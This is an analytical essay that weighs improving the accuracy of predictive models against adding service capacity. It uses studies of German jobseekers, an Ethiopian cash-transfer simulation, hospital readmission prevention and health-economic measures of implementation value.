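The first-mile result depends on the unit used to measure accuracy. Increasing R² from 1 to 2 per cent raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.14, while increasing it from 50 to 51 per cent raises the correlation by less than 0.01. Perdomo's earlier paper measured accuracy by correlation. If the table did the same, in steps of 0.01, every figure in it would be above 1. A ratio of 1 therefore has no special meaning until somebody works out what each step would cost.

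The researchers then tested the idea on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15 per cent of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

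An office that could screen 10 per cent of jobseekers would find 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed, and one that could screen 25 per cent would find 56 per cent. To find 75 per cent, it would have to screen about 40 per cent. For each extra percentage point of jobseekers screened, the office would find nearly two more percentage points of the long-term unemployed when expanding from 10 to 25 per cent, and about 1.3 when expanding from 25 to 40 per cent.

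With this model, the office would generally find more of the target group by raising capacity ten points than by raising R² ten points. If it had been choosing people at random, improving prediction would have helped more than adding capacity, once the office could screen at least 10 per cent of people.

The researchers also tried a decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper. Its R² was about 5 points lower than the complex model's, and it found 1 to 8 per cent fewer high-risk jobseekers, depending on capacity. An office could make up the difference by screening more people, so it can compare the cost of the extra screenings with the cost of running the complex model.

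The simulation of a better model shrank every prediction error by the same proportion. Real improvements are less even, and the paper's own complex model was better than the decision tree mainly at telling apart the longer unemployment spells. The paper also counted how many people the office would find, but didn't measure how many of them would get a job sooner as a result.

### A different goal can reverse the answer

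In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) also account for what each investment costs. In one case, they use survey data on 4,694 households to simulate a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia. The programme pays $100 a year to the households it predicts are poorest, based on a short survey that costs $13 per household. The programme can spend more money on surveys, which improves its targeting, or on payments to more households.

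The starting point is a programme that surveys 20 per cent of households and pays 5 per cent. If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, paying slightly more households helps far more than surveying the same number of extra households. But a payment costs about eight times as much as a survey. These two differences cancel, so the programme already divides its money well between surveys and payments.

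The researchers then changed the aim, counting a payment as worth more to a poorer household. Under their formula, a household that consumes half as much as the average gains roughly seven times as much from the same $100 as an average household does. Counting only households below the line treats the very poor and the slightly poor alike, so it gives little reason to tell them apart. The new measure makes that distinction much more valuable, so the programme should move money from payments to surveys.

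They also returned to the German jobseekers to ask which data were worth collecting. Most of the improvement came from records of people's past dealings with the employment agency, and the four other groups of data added comparatively little. If each group cost as much as five points of capacity, an agency would do best to obtain the most informative data early and then spend mainly on capacity.

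### A better model or a second clinic day

In the hospital readmission study, *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, accuracy mattered a lot even though capacity was very scarce. The researchers used the records of 19,331 surgical admissions at a hospital in Los Angeles, 5 per cent of which led to a readmission through the emergency department within 30 days. They simulated a clinician who sees the eight patients at highest risk on each working day and prevents a tenth of the readmissions that those patients would otherwise have.

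Only the better of the two models (AUROC 0.854, versus 0.728) used laboratory results. The table shows how many of the patients the clinician saw were later readmitted, according to the hospital's records, and the estimated saving after paying the clinician.

| Working days | Readmissions among patients seen, without lab results | With lab results | Net saving, without lab results | With lab results |
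|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 155 | 258 | $150,600 | $301,990 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 263 | 423 | $233,870 | $469,070 |
| Monday to Friday | 502 | 672 | $272,800 | $523,850 |

A hospital that starts with the weaker model and one day a week of a clinician's time can reach about 105 more of these patients by either switching to the better model or adding a second day. The second day costs $72,600 in clinician time. The study leaves out the cost of setting up either model, but based on the net savings, switching is the better purchase if it costs less than about $68,000.

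Each purchase also makes the other more valuable, because a better model puts more suitable people just below the cut-off, where the next place will go. A second day reaches 108 more readmissions with the weaker model and 165 more with the better one. The German table shows the same pattern. With capacity for 5 per cent, the ratio rises from 6.3 to 14 as the model improves.

This result is compatible with Perdomo's. He compares equally small steps, whereas the hospital could take a very large one, from 0.728 to 0.854, by using laboratory results. Few services can improve their model that much.

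The readmission study can also seem to contradict Perdomo because it emphasises relative differences. Its summary for general readers, *Beyond predictive metrics*, reports that the better model prevented 3 times as many readmissions as the existing HOSPITAL score when the clinician worked only on Mondays, but 1.5 times as many when the clinician worked five days a week. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also finds in a simulation that allocating care by expected benefit, instead of by a fixed risk cut-off, has a larger relative advantage when capacity is scarcer.

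These are percentages of a small total. In the readmission study, the better model reached 172 more readmissions than HOSPITAL with one day a week and 235 more with five, so its absolute lead grew with capacity. With further increases, the lead would eventually shrink, and it would disappear if the clinician could see every patient.

Making predictions earlier can help as much as making them more accurate. HOSPITAL had an AUROC of 0.717, close to that of the weaker model, but on the Monday schedule it reached only 86 readmissions, compared with 155 for the weaker model. HOSPITAL uses length of stay, so it can't be calculated until the day of discharge, and a clinician who works only on Mondays can't use it for patients who go home on other days.

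### What it is worth to remove an obstacle

Health economists ask a similar question about treatments that a health service has approved but doesn't fully deliver. They first convert health into money. A treatment's *net monetary benefit* is the health it adds, multiplied by what the health service is willing to pay for a unit of health, minus the extra cost. The *value of perfect implementation* is then

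n × (net monetary benefit per patient without obstacles − p × net monetary benefit per patient with obstacles)

where n is the number of eligible patients and p is the proportion who get the treatment. This is the gap between the optimistic and the achieved gain, in money, so a manager can compare it directly with the price of closing the gap. It is the most that removing the obstacles could be worth.

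*Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* calculates this for a genetic test that shows which lung cancer patients should get the drug crizotinib. Without obstacles, testing would bring the UK a net benefit of about £6.4 million a year, with each year of healthy life valued at £50,000.

| Obstacle | Yearly loss | Share of the possible benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals don't know how to get funding for the test | £4,907,893 | 77% |
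| Too few laboratory staff | £808,746 | 13% |
| Some testing in small local laboratories | £7,773 | 0.1% |
| All three together | £5,289,414 | 83% |

The first obstacle keeps patients from being tested at all, while the other two make testing slower, worse or more expensive for those who get it. With all three obstacles, the share of the possible benefit achieved is 17 per cent.

The largest figure, £4.9 million, is also the least certain. The researchers had no data on what hospitals knew about funding, so they used the proportion of eligible patients tested in nine countries, 23 per cent. The figure therefore includes losses from patients going untested for any reason, and an information campaign might recover only part of it.

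The losses also overlap, so the value of removing one obstacle depends on which others remain. By a rough calculation from the study's totals, hiring enough laboratory staff while only 23 per cent of patients get the test would gain about £0.4 million a year, half what the table implies. Testing everyone with the present staff would gain about £3.6 million.

The usual formula also assumes that every additional patient benefits equally, as *Implementing Interventions with Varying Marginal Cost-Effectiveness* explains. This is a poor assumption when a model has already picked out the patients at highest risk. The invented hospital gains an average of 5.6 units per patient from its 100 highest-risk patients. Another 100 places would gain only 120 units, rather than the 560 expected at that rate.

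Some losses are temporary. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) separates the losses from slow, low and delayed uptake. A hospital whose doctors are gradually getting used to a model's alerts may not need to spend as much as one where use has leveled off at a low rate.

### Scarce places and uneven demand

According to the review *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, the most common method in this field compares four situations, in which information and implementation are each either perfect or as they are now. The same comparison works for a model and the number of places available. The next table uses the invented hospital's original arrangement, in which staff choose at random among the flagged patients.

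| | 100 places | 50 places |
|---|---|---|
| Present gain | 340 | 170 |
| Gain with a place for every flag | 680 | 680 |
| Gain with a perfect model and the same places | 1,000 | 500 |
| Gain with both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 100 places, one for each case, perfecting the model would add 660 units and removing the shortage would add 340. With 50 places, removing the shortage would add more, 510 units compared with 330 for perfecting the model. With no places, a perfect model would add nothing. For *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, Arakelyan, Anand and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 health and social care professionals in Scotland. One GP said that for practices without the capacity to respond, a prediction "just is another burden".

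It is harder to say how scarce places are when demand varies from day to day. For example, a ward with three places a day and an average of three flagged patients a day has too few places on 35 per cent of days. If each patient treated gains 3.4 units on average, a fourth place adds 0.35 × 3.4 = 1.2 units a day, and a fifth adds about 0.6.

A better model would help on every day with at least one flag. The ward treats an average of 2.33 patients a day, so raising the average gain per patient from 3.4 to 3.9 units would add as much benefit as the fourth place, if the number of flags stayed the same. A manager who looked only at the days when the ward turned patients away would value the fourth place at 3.4 units and might buy it even when the better model was cheaper.

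Neither purchase is urgent while staff are filling the places at random. Treating the highest-risk patients first, or raising the cut-off if staff can't rank patients, would give the invented hospital 220 more units with the same model and the same 100 places. Chan and colleagues point out that a service can adjust its cut-off without retraining the model.
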